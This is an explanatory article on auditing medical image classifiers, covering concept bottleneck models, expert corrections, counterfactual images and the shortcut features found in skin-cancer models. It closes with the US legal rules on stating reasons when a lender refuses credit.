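A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), converts the score into a probability of melanoma, so a score of 0 means 50%. In a trained model, the weights would come from data, but the calculation would be the same.

Suppose the model's predicted values for a mole are 0.9 for the veil, 0.1 for an atypical pigment network, 0.8 for irregular dots and 0.1 for irregular streaks. The score is 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 2.5 = 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of melanoma. A dermatologist notices that the "veil" is a reflection and sets its value to 0. The score changes by

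(true value − predicted value) × weight = (0 − 0.9) × 2 = −1.8

The new score is −1.4, and the probability falls to 20%. Correcting the streaks from 0.1 to 0 instead would have lowered the probability only to 57%. The melanoma verdict therefore depended on the veil, and the dermatologist can see this without trusting anyone's account of how the model works.

Correcting the value of a criterion shows how the model uses that criterion, which may differ from how the criterion relates to the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling could still improve the predicted grade, because swelling is a useful clue.

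On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten criteria reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The team simulated these corrections by copying in the recorded values, most of which came from a single radiologist, so some of them were probably wrong. A radiologist who corrects a model in practice will make mistakes too.

The training method affected how well corrections worked. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best once all ten criteria were correct, since its verdict network had learned from radiologists' values. When the team trained a joint model with λ at only 0.01, corrections made its grades slightly worse, because its verdict network had learned from ten numbers that did not closely match the criteria. Corrections also helped less when the verdict network was a single linear layer, although the model was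 about as accurate without them. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. An auditor cannot infer how a model will respond to corrections from its accuracy on the criteria and the verdict, so the auditor has to test the corrections directly.

### A melanoma system that counts signs

Chanda and colleagues followed the same plan in their 2024 melanoma system, but used a counting rule instead of a trained verdict network. They took 3,611 images of melanomas and naevi with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from a public collection and had 14 dermatologists annotate them. One dermatologist annotated every image and the other 13 took 200 to 300 lesions each, so at least two people described each lesion. The dermatologists chose from ten signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns, and eight signs of a naevus, such as a single pattern in a single colour, and outlined where they saw each sign on the lesion.

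The network learned to predict the signs. An additional loss penalised it when the image regions that most influenced a prediction differed from the regions the dermatologists had outlined. The system diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two signs of it. The team chose two because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms. The rule resembles the seven-point checklist at its standard threshold, where no single criterion is enough.

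On a test set of 100 melanomas and 100 naevi, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 81% (95% confidence interval about 76% to 86%), against 80% (74% to 85%) for an ordinary network that learned only from the diagnoses. Counting signs did not visibly reduce accuracy, although a test of this size could miss a difference of a few points.

The network also relied less on the skin around the lesion, where ink and rulers usually appear. By one measure, the average influence of a pixel inside the lesion was 35.9 times that of a pixel outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. Training had rewarded this focus on the lesion, so the result confirms that the extra loss worked, but it does not establish which feature inside the lesion the network used for each sign.

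The labels are less reassuring, because the annotators knew each lesion's diagnosis when they explained it and may have reported signs they would otherwise have doubted. A sign counted as present if any annotator chose it. One item on the naevus list, "melanoma simulator", covers naevi that look like melanomas, so an annotator can apply it only after deciding that the lesion is a naevus. One annotator chose this item for most of the naevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a naevus. It didn't affect the verdicts, which depend only on the signs of melanoma, but it repeated the diagnosis without giving the reader a reason for it.

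The team compared the system's explanations with those of clinicians by measuring the overlap between their lists of signs. The overlap is twice the number of shared signs divided by the total length of the two lists. If one list has two signs and the other three, with one in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average was 0.27 between the system and a clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians. Clinicians mostly gave different reasons from one another, so what Chanda and colleagues describe as strong alignment is strong only by the clinicians' own standard. The overlap was higher when the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a naevus (0.23). The counting rule ensures that the system's explanations of melanoma are faithful, because the listed signs are the ones that produced the verdict. The overlap does not measure faithfulness.

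In the reader study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions without help, then with the system's verdict, and then with the verdict and its explanation. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the verdict and 73.2% with both. The gain from the verdict was clear, but the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three. Yet with the explanation, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by about 18%.

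Extra trust is welcome only when the system is right. When it was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time if they saw only the verdict and 67.9% of the time if they also saw the explanation. The average increase was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the study is compatible with no effect, but also with a substantial rise in misplaced agreement. The study provides no evidence that explanations led clinicians to reject wrong verdicts more often, although in principle clinicians can check the signs that led to a verdict if they can see them.

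### Criteria beside the verdict

A network can also predict the criteria and the verdict as separate outputs computed from the same image features. Koh and colleagues also tested this arrangement and found it about as accurate as the bottleneck. However, changing a predicted criterion has no effect on the verdict, because the verdict does not depend on it. Both kinds of model may look the same to a user, who sees a diagnosis with a list of findings below it.

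The successor to the 2024 melanoma system has this side-by-side design. The counting rule could learn only from images with annotated signs, which limited how well the system worked on new images. The team therefore added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without annotations. This removed the guarantee that the diagnosis follows from the signs, but balanced accuracy rose to 86.5% on images from the same sources as the training data, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from another clinic, the two were about equal (76.9% and 77.1%).

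Dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with this version's explanations than with its verdict alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight naevi. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the verdict alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a gain of 2.8 percentage points (P = 0.013), or less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was significant in the larger group, tracked by webcam, but not among the 25 who used a dedicated eye tracker.

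Several differences could explain why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The newer system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. The order may also have mattered, since everyone diagnosed the same images first without the explanation and then with it. The team thinks the dermatologists are unlikely to have remembered the images, citing evidence that doctors recognise few scans they have seen before, but a control group that saw the images twice without any explanation could have ruled this out.

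The dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, whether or not it gave an explanation. When the system was wrong, the analysis found no significant difference between the conditions with and without an explanation. The two studies suggest that explanations in the profession's own terms may help doctors a little. They also show that a helpful explanation is not necessarily faithful, because the only significant gain came from the system whose verdict does not depend on the signs it lists.

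Zhong and colleagues used a third arrangement in a breast-ultrasound system called IBUS, which they described in October 2026. The radiologist describes the lesion's shape, margin, orientation, echo pattern, calcifications and posterior features in BI-RADS terms, and these descriptions serve as the criteria. The network combines them with the image to estimate the probability of cancer, and separately suggests BI-RADS categories by finding similar past cases. In one malignant case, removing the word "indistinct" from the description lowered the estimate by 74 percentage points. But the image also affects the estimate directly, through what researchers call a side channel, so the network can obtain information about the margin from the image even if the radiologist's description omits it.

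The team collected images from 9,941 patients in 20 datasets and tested the system on 14 of them. It gave a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion 82.4% of the time, and it beat six other systems on 11 of the 14 datasets. The comparison favours IBUS because it received a radiologist's description of each lesion, while the others worked from images. When the team retrained it without information about the margin, the 82.4% figure fell to 78.1%, the largest drop from removing any descriptor.

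Eight radiologists then assessed 300 cases alone and, more than two weeks later, assessed them again with the system. On average, they detected 67.9% of cancers alone and 74.0% with the system, while the share of benign lesions they correctly cleared hardly changed (83.0% and 83.6%). The radiologists had to write out the descriptors only in the second round, so some of the improvement may come from describing each lesion systematically before judging it, which requires no AI. Agreement among the radiologists on the diagnosis also rose, from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.61, as would be expected when all eight use the same system.

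IBUS also allows a simple internal check, because its BI-RADS category and its probability of cancer come from different calculations and can contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues excluded lesions that the system placed in category 2 (benign) with a probability of cancer above 50%, and lesions in category 5 with a probability below 50%. Among the remaining cases, category 2 contained no cancers and category 5 no benign lesions. A radiologist can use the check to find cases that need a second look, but not to determine which of the two outputs is wrong.

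### Corrections that make a verdict worse

Even in a strict bottleneck, correcting only some of the model's errors can make a correct verdict wrong. Suppose a second mole gets the same predicted values as the first, and so the same 60% probability of melanoma, but this one is a melanoma. The model has again mistaken a reflection for a veil, and it has also missed an atypical pigment network. The two errors cancel out. If a dermatologist corrects only the veil, the probability falls to 20% and the verdict becomes wrong. If she also corrects the pigment network, the probability returns to 60%.

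Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often correcting only some attributes makes a model worse. They trained models to identify bird species from 50 attributes and a side channel, using 80 different sets of attributes, and then simulated corrections in 512 random orders. One training method rewarded the models for doing well once all 50 attributes were correct. It succeeded on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average loss was at some stage higher than before any correction. Few users would correct all 50 attributes, so the intermediate stages matter more in practice. The problem was worse when the attributes explained less about the species.

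As a remedy, the team penalized the model during training whenever one more correction raised the loss. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the harm at the worst stage fell by 93%. Accuracy before correction barely changed (78.2% and 78.1%).

In November 2026, Lai and colleagues asked whether models with less harm really make better use of corrections. Their audit measures the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right diagnosis, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. Harm is the average rise in loss across a set of corrections, counting those that lower it as zero. Useful gain is the average fall, counting those that raise it as zero. The two are linked by an identity:

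loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

The loss before correction measures how good the starting prediction is. In the mole example, setting the veil to 0 reduces the loss on the benign mole from 0.91 to 0.22, a gain of 0.69. The same correction raises the loss on the melanoma from 0.51 to 1.62, a harm of 1.11.

Suppose another model starts from the same 60% but responds to corrections only a tenth as strongly. Setting the veil to 0 lowers its probability of melanoma to 55%. The harm on the melanoma is just 0.08, but the useful gain on the benign mole is only 0.10. Judged by harm alone, this model looks about 14 times safer than the first, although it largely ignored the dermatologist both times, and a model that ignored her completely would have zero harm.

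Starting from a worse prediction has a similar effect. If a model gives the melanoma a probability of 30% at first and 20% after the correction, the harm is about 0.4 instead of 1.11. The final prediction is just as bad as in the earlier example, and the harm is smaller only because the model was already wrong before the correction.

Lai and colleagues found both effects in trained models. On three collections of breast-ultrasound images, they compared a training method that minimises the average loss over an image's possible corrections with one that minimises the worst loss. They gave both models the same starting prediction, so only their responses to corrections could differ. In all 21 comparisons, the worst-case method reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more, and its corrected diagnoses were worse on average. On one public collection, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.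 The comparisons reuse the same images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies.

The audit also re-examined the penalty that Verghese and colleagues had proposed for the bird models. The penalty again reduced harm for all 80 sets of attributes, but it also increased the loss for all 80. After the team adjusted the models' overall confidence, almost all of that increase was present before any correction. In a separate test with identical starting predictions, models trained with the penalty kept 8.5% of the harm of single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain. Scaling down the responses of models trained without the penalty gave practically the same average results, which indicates that the penalty had mostly made the models less responsive.

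These findings apply most clearly to models that predict the criteria badly. On one ultrasound collection, the models predicted every descriptor less accurately than someone who always chose its most common value. In cases where the reference model predicted most descriptors correctly, harm and useful gain fell by similar amounts, and the worst-case method had no clear net disadvantage. A test on 146 reserved cases agreed with the main result in direction but was too small to be conclusive. The corrections were also simulated, so the study does not show how radiologists would choose what to correct. However, the accounting identity holds for any model, and an auditor who reports harm without also reporting useful gain and the starting loss can easily recommend the model that responds least to corrections.

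### What the design guarantees

In a strict concept bottleneck, two images that produce the same criterion values always get the same verdict, however else they differ. An auditor can read the values, recompute the verdict and work out exactly how correcting a value would change it. Few other designs let an auditor check so directly whether a verdict depends on the stated criteria. The same-verdict guarantee depends on how the model's parts connect, so the auditor has to inspect those connections and cannot rely on the model's name or what its interface displays.

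| System | Who judges the criteria | How the system computes the verdict | Effect of correcting one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, knee X-rays | Model | Small network that receives only the ten criteria | Verdict recomputed from the new value |
| Gao and colleagues, skin lesions | Model | Weighted sum of criterion scores | Verdict recomputed from the new value |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 melanoma system | Model | Melanoma if it detects two or more signs | Verdict changes only if the count crosses two |
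| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 eye-tracking study | Model | Separate output from the image features | None |
| Zhong and colleagues, breast ultrasound | Radiologist | Network that combines the description with the image | Verdict may change, but the image also affects it |

Even in the most strictly wired model, a value may not measure the criterion it is labelled with. For the bird models, the attribute records for individual photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the collection had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged, even if its wings were out of sight. A network can match such labels by recognising the species and filling in the attributes that go with it.

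In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels in this bird collection matched the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Classifiers trained on those individual annotations identified the species correctly in only about 37% of cases, compared with about 80% for the jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues. The annotated attributes cannot account for accuracy that high, so the predicted values probably carried additional information about the species. This leakage can occur even if every verdict passes through the bottleneck.

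How people labelled the criteria is therefore as important to an audit as the architecture. Gao and colleagues gave every melanoma the same description, which allows the same shortcut as the bird labels. The dermatologists who annotated the 2024 melanoma system's images described each lesion individually but knew its diagnosis. Lai and colleagues had readers label each ultrasound image without knowing the diagnosis or the model's predictions. Labels made without that knowledge give an auditor the fairest test of whether a model's "margin" score reflects the actual margin, and they are worth collecting for a sample of cases even if the developer trained the model on cheaper labels.

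## Checking an existing model against the criteria from outside

Many medical image classifiers have no bottleneck. They learned from images and diagnoses alone, so they give an auditor no value to read or correct for a criterion such as a blue-white veil. Researchers have mainly used three methods to check such classifiers without retraining them.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor does | Result | Main weakness |
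|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | The model's internal activations, and example images of each criterion | Finds the direction in the activations that goes with a criterion, then measures how the verdict responds to it | A sensitivity score for each criterion | The direction may follow something else that the example images share |
| Automatic labelling | Images, the model's verdicts and the names of the criteria | Lets an image-text model score every image on every criterion, then compares the scores with the verdicts | A list of criteria that go with certain verdicts or errors | A criterion can go with a verdict without affecting it |
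| Counterfactual images | The model itself, a large image collection and experts | Trains a generator to alter images until the verdict changes, then asks experts what changed | Named changes, each with a direction | The generator may change several things at once |

### Why a heat map cannot name a criterion

The most familiar tool for explaining an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the classifier's decision. It can show that a classifier responded to a ruler or an ink mark beside a mole, but not which criterion the classifier used, because several criteria can occupy the same pixels. If the map highlights the centre of a mole, the classifier may have responded to a veil, to irregular dots or to the dark colour there. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large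 multimodal models* that other properties, such as the overall brightness of a photograph, have no location.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried three common kinds of heat map on a melanoma classifier. They learned only that the classifier may focus on the lesion, and even that finding depended on the kind of map.

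People also misread heat maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written on them. The team then tested the networks on pictures without captions to establish whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Fifty people tried to judge this from heat maps. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they felt very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

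### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors as an alternative. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. The auditor collects images that show a criterion, such as moles with a veil, and a set of random images, then records the activations of both sets in one layer. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and moving activations along it makes them more like those of moles with a veil.

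The auditor then calculates how fast the melanoma score rises for a small step in that direction:

sensitivity = gradient of the melanoma score · concept activation vector

The gradient lists how strongly the score responds to each activation. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. The criterion's final score is the share of melanoma images for which the sensitivity is positive. Some directions are meaningless, so the auditor repeats the procedure with different random sets, typically 500, and keeps the criterion only if its final score differs consistently from 0.5.

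Suppose a layer has two activations. The first rises with surgeons' ink and the second with the veil, and the melanoma score is three times the first, so the gradient is (3, 0). A direction that captured only the veil would be (0, 1). Its sensitivity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct because the score does not depend on the veil. But if many of the auditor's veil images also contain ink, the learned direction might be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 1.8 for every image, the final score is 1.0, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the veil raises the melanoma score. Repeating the test with new random sets would not reveal the mistake, because the veil images stay the same.

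The final score also counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, not how large it is, so a criterion that barely affects any verdict can score as high as a decisive one.

The method can still produce useful leads. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the criteria doctors associate with that grade scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high, which was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1.

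### Information that is present but not used

A criterion can be readable from a model's activations without affecting the verdict. In the two-activation example, the second activation shows which moles have a veil, but the melanoma score does not depend on that activation. Researchers usually check readability with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the criterion from the activations. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, cautions that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the finding to form its answer.

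In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can mislead an auditor. They trained a skin-cancer network on images without one artefact, an overlay that imitates a microscope lens, then audited it with images in which the overlay was correlated with melanoma. The network could not have learned to rely on the overlay. Yet the linear probe gave the overlay more importance as the correlation in the audit images increased, up to 12% of the total across 18 artefacts and diagnoses. Two versions of concept activation vectors also flagged the overlay.

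The team's own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the criteria and the diagnosis at once, and reports how much remains unexplained. Where two criteria overlap, it assigns the shared part to the stronger one. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unseen overlay. It also showed that the overlay was present in the network's early layers and faded in the later ones. In a second network, which had learned to exploit the overlay, its share stayed large up to the diagnosis.

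ICON is more accurate than the alternatives but far from exact. In simulations with known answers, its average error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the next-best method. ICON assigns the overlap between two closely related criteria to the stronger one, so it could understate the weaker one when a model uses both.

### Automatic labels from an image-text model

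Example images with expert labels are scarce, but MONET, an image-text model for dermatology, can label images automatically. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, MONET's developers trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks to place matching images and descriptions close together in a shared mathematical space. To label a mole, the auditor enters the name of a criterion, such as "blue-white veil", and MONET calculates how close the image is to that phrase. The auditor can then check which criteria correlate with the classifier's outputs or its errors. This requires only the classifier's outputs, so it also works for commercial models whose activations are secret.

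However, the comparison can't show whether a feature affects the model's predictions or is only correlated with them. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a hospital where the X-rays of pneumonia patients usually have a marker in the corner. A model that bases its predictions only on the lungs will still predict pneumonia more often for X-rays with the marker. An auditor who uses that hospital's images would report the marker as important, although removing it wouldn't change the predictions.

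Visual concept ranking combines automatic labels with concept activation vectors. An image-text model scores images on about 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms. For each word, the method finds a direction in the audited model's activations and measures how sensitive the model's answer is to that direction.

The team tested visual concept ranking on models trained to classify simple shapes. One feature counted against an answer during training but was correlated with that answer in the audit images. Visual concept ranking identified the feature's true effect in 92% of 60 trials, while a purely correlational method similar to MONET's did so in 18%. In an earlier test, visual concept ranking failed on features defined by their position in the image, which heat maps handle well.

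### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

A counterfactual is a version of a case altered just enough to change the model's decision. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the veil could edit the veil out of the image, but the classifier may depend on features nobody suspects. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a generator to find changes that alter the decision, and asked dermatologists to name them. They released the audit as a preprint in May 2023. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) reports that *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published it.

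The preprint covers five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm is an academic model whose later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. The fifth, which the team retrained, is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

The team trained two generators for each classifier, one on a collection of dermoscopic images and one on a collection of ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator takes a real image and a target, such as a malignancy score between 0.8 and 0.9, and produces an altered image. Training penalises the generator if the classifier's score misses the target, if a second network can tell the altered image from a real one, or if the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original. The last penalty keeps the changes small, and the team lowered its weight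 from 100 to 3, until the changes were large enough to see.

An earlier version of the technique also gave the generator the verdict each image was supposed to receive. This could mislead an auditor, because the generator might add features typical of melanoma images even if the classifier doesn't respond to them. To test this, the team put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators, but trained the classifier on images without dots. The earlier version changed the dot along with the verdict, while the team's version left it unchanged.

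For each original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The team kept a pair only if both images were classified as intended and neither of two dermatologists had rejected an image for visible flaws. They used the same 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals for all five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs.

Both dermatologists then assessed the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had called malignant, and the order was random. They stated which image looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms.

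For each classifier, the team ranked the attributes by how often the dermatologists had noted them. They then added up each attribute's ranks across the five classifiers, and the attributes with the lowest totals placed highest overall. An attribute counted as pointing towards malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant image at least twice as often as in the benign one.

An attribute can rank high without having a large effect on the verdict, because its rank also depends on how many images it applies to, which changes the generator tends to make, and how easily dermatologists notice those changes.

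### Recognised criteria and other influences

The table lists some of the attributes that the dermatologists noted.

| Attribute | Influence on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A recognised warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Influenced DeepDerm and both apps on dermoscopic images | Major criterion on the seven-point checklist |
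| Blue-white veil | Influenced some classifiers, most clearly the competition model | Major criterion on the seven-point checklist |
| Skin grooves around the lesion | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established role |
| Hair around the lesion | Mostly towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | No established role |
| Pink tint of the surrounding skin | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | No established role |

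Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both image types, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers therefore share an important warning sign with dermatologists, but the seven-point checklist scores irregular pigmentation rather than darkness, so a classifier that responds to any dark lesion is not applying the checklist's criterion. ModelDerm, the exception, had never trained on dermoscopic images.

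On clinical photographs, darker skin around the lesion was the second most frequent difference overall, and it was consistently associated with predictions of malignancy. It was most prominent for the competition model, which had trained only on images of light skin. The generated images don't show whether the difference was in skin tone or lighting, but either would be a concern because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

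Some influences outside the guidelines may be informative. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for instance, can indicate sun exposure. The influence of hair is harder to justify. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggested to Stanford HAI that a training collection may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain a classifier that associates hair with melanoma, but on dermoscopic images hair mostly pushed predictions away from melanoma.

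Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, although others diagnosed real lesions more accurately. Scanoma also wrongly classified a benign lesion as melanoma, partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. Agreement with dermatologists on altered images is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier is accurate or ignores irrelevant features.

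### Confirming the effect of tint

The generator may change several attributes at once, so DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm the findings by changing one attribute at a time. No reliable tool could add or remove an atypical pigment network without affecting anything else, but an image's colour is easy to change, so they shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in various directions and compared each classifier's output before and after.

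The results matched the dermatologists' observations. DeepDerm assigned lower malignancy scores to pinker images, while Scanoma assigned higher ones. The largest average change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different camera setting or lamp could therefore change how a model classifies the same mole. The experiment directly confirms the effect of tint, but the evidence for the effects of hair and skin texture still comes from the generated images.

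### Counterfactual images of tissue and the retina

More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, MoPaDi. It condenses a small image of tumour tissue into 512 numbers, shifts them in the direction that favours another diagnosis, and regenerates the image. Pathologists compare the two versions and describe which structures have appeared or disappeared.

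One of the study's classifiers predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, from stained tissue. Stain colour is a possible shortcut, like tint in skin images. The team separated the effects of colour and tissue structure and found that structure accounted for most of the change in the predictions. This is more reassuring than the results for skin classifiers. However, the study's classifiers work from the same kind of numbers that MoPaDi calculates, so an auditor could not apply MoPaDi unchanged to another company's finished product.

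Realistic images do not guarantee a faithful explanation. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generated photographs of the retina that experts could not tell from real ones. The generated cross-sectional scans also looked realistic, but experts identified them more often than chance. To obtain meaningful changes, the team guided the generator with two classifiers, an accurate one and a less accurate one that resists tiny image manipulations. Using both may suit the team's aim of teaching clinicians and patients, but the pictures do not isolate what the accurate classifier depends on. A generator that has learned what disease looks like may also add signs that the classifier does not use, as in the red-dot test.

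### Whether newer models rely on the same features

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that newly trained melanoma classifiers still respond strongly to pigmentation and colour. Their generator has a setting for each of the seven checklist criteria. The team raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the others fixed and recorded how a classifier's melanoma score changed.

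Raising the pigmentation setting increased the score for all 15 classifiers trained on one public collection and all six trained on another. The average increase in the first group was 3.12 on the logit scale, enough to raise a 5% probability of melanoma to 54%. Changing only the overall colour of an image also shifted the scores.

An atypical pigment network is a major criterion, but the pigment-network setting had almost no average effect on the six classifiers tested first. No dermatologist checked the images, so the generator may have produced ordinary networks instead of atypical ones. The veil setting did not work well enough to test the veil.

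The team also tested the audit method on control classifiers, each trained to detect one known criterion. The generated images revealed the right criterion for all 16 controls in the main test, while concept activation vectors revealed it for 11.

An earlier control for the veil failed because its labels were poor. Almost no images had a clear veil, so the supposed high-veil and low-veil groups differed more in blood vessels than in veils. The generated images correctly showed a response to vessels, but concept activation vectors wrongly indicated a response to the veil because their example images were chosen using the same labels.

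Another 18 classifiers were trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so they could not have learned what distinguishes melanoma. Pigmentation still had the largest effect on 11 of them, although the average effect was only about a quarter as large as on the classifiers trained on unshuffled diagnoses. An auditor who only ranks the criteria could therefore mistake a general response to dark images for medical knowledge.

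The pigmentation setting, too, changed more than one feature. According to a separate model that scored the images, it increased signs of a veil more than twice as much as it increased pigmentation. In a follow-up analysis, the veil accounted for at most 18% of the setting's effect on the melanoma score. The settings cover only the checklist, so the study cannot show whether newer classifiers also respond to hair or skin texture.

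Janizek and colleagues found other shortcuts in OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that answer questions about images. Visual concept ranking linked the answer "malignant" to the words "tattoo" and "purpura". The images that best matched these words showed doctors' blue or purple ink marks. To confirm the effect of the ink, the team added purple dots to generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy on dark skin, but on light skin they did so only when the prompt contained no worked examples. Another model in the family gave lower probabilities for pictures of the face, neck or scalp than for plain skin, so it might miss cancers there.

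OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, and neither study audited the leading commercial models. Visual concept ranking requires access to a model's gradients, which users of commercial models do not have. But an auditor could test any model that accepts images by adding ink marks to a photograph and comparing the model's answers before and after.

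## Credit: turning a model's score into stated reasons for refusal

A credit model is easier to audit than an image classifier in one respect, because its inputs are already named figures, such as the number of late payments or the age of the oldest account. Nobody has to search the model's activations for them. But a modern model may combine hundreds of these figures, and a US lender that refuses an applicant has to reduce them to a few principal reasons.

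### What a refusal notice has to state

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify two purposes for this requirement. Lenders who have to explain their refusals should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can improve their position or correct a mistake in their file.

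A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". It also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even one that makes little sense to the applicant, such as "age of automobile".

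The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the application fails the scorecard, the lender takes the reasons from the scorecard. If it passes and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons come from the officer's review, even if the officer considered factors already in the scorecard. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a bankruptcy, and they must give the bankruptcy as the reason. An auditor therefore has to find out which stage produced a refusal before analysing the model, because even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain a loan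 officer's refusal.

Lenders cannot simply copy the list of "key factors" that comes with a credit score as their reasons for refusal either. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose those factors, but the CFPB does not accept that disclosure as a statement of the lender's own reasons.

Many lenders take their wording from the CFPB's sample form or use similarly broad categories. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, write that lenders do this for clarity, to reduce regulatory uncertainty, and to reveal less about how they make decisions. However, as in the earlier example of bank references, a lender that ticks a box on the form does not comply if the box does not state the real reason.

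### Federal rules at the end of 2026

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to refusals that involve complex algorithms. The 2022 circular also reminded lenders to validate any method that only approximates the model it explains. The agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official commentary, neither of which exempts complex models. Lenders therefore still have to state accurate reasons.

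The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April and in force since July, also leaves the notice duty in place. It changes the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. Most importantly, it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group without a legitimate justification. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

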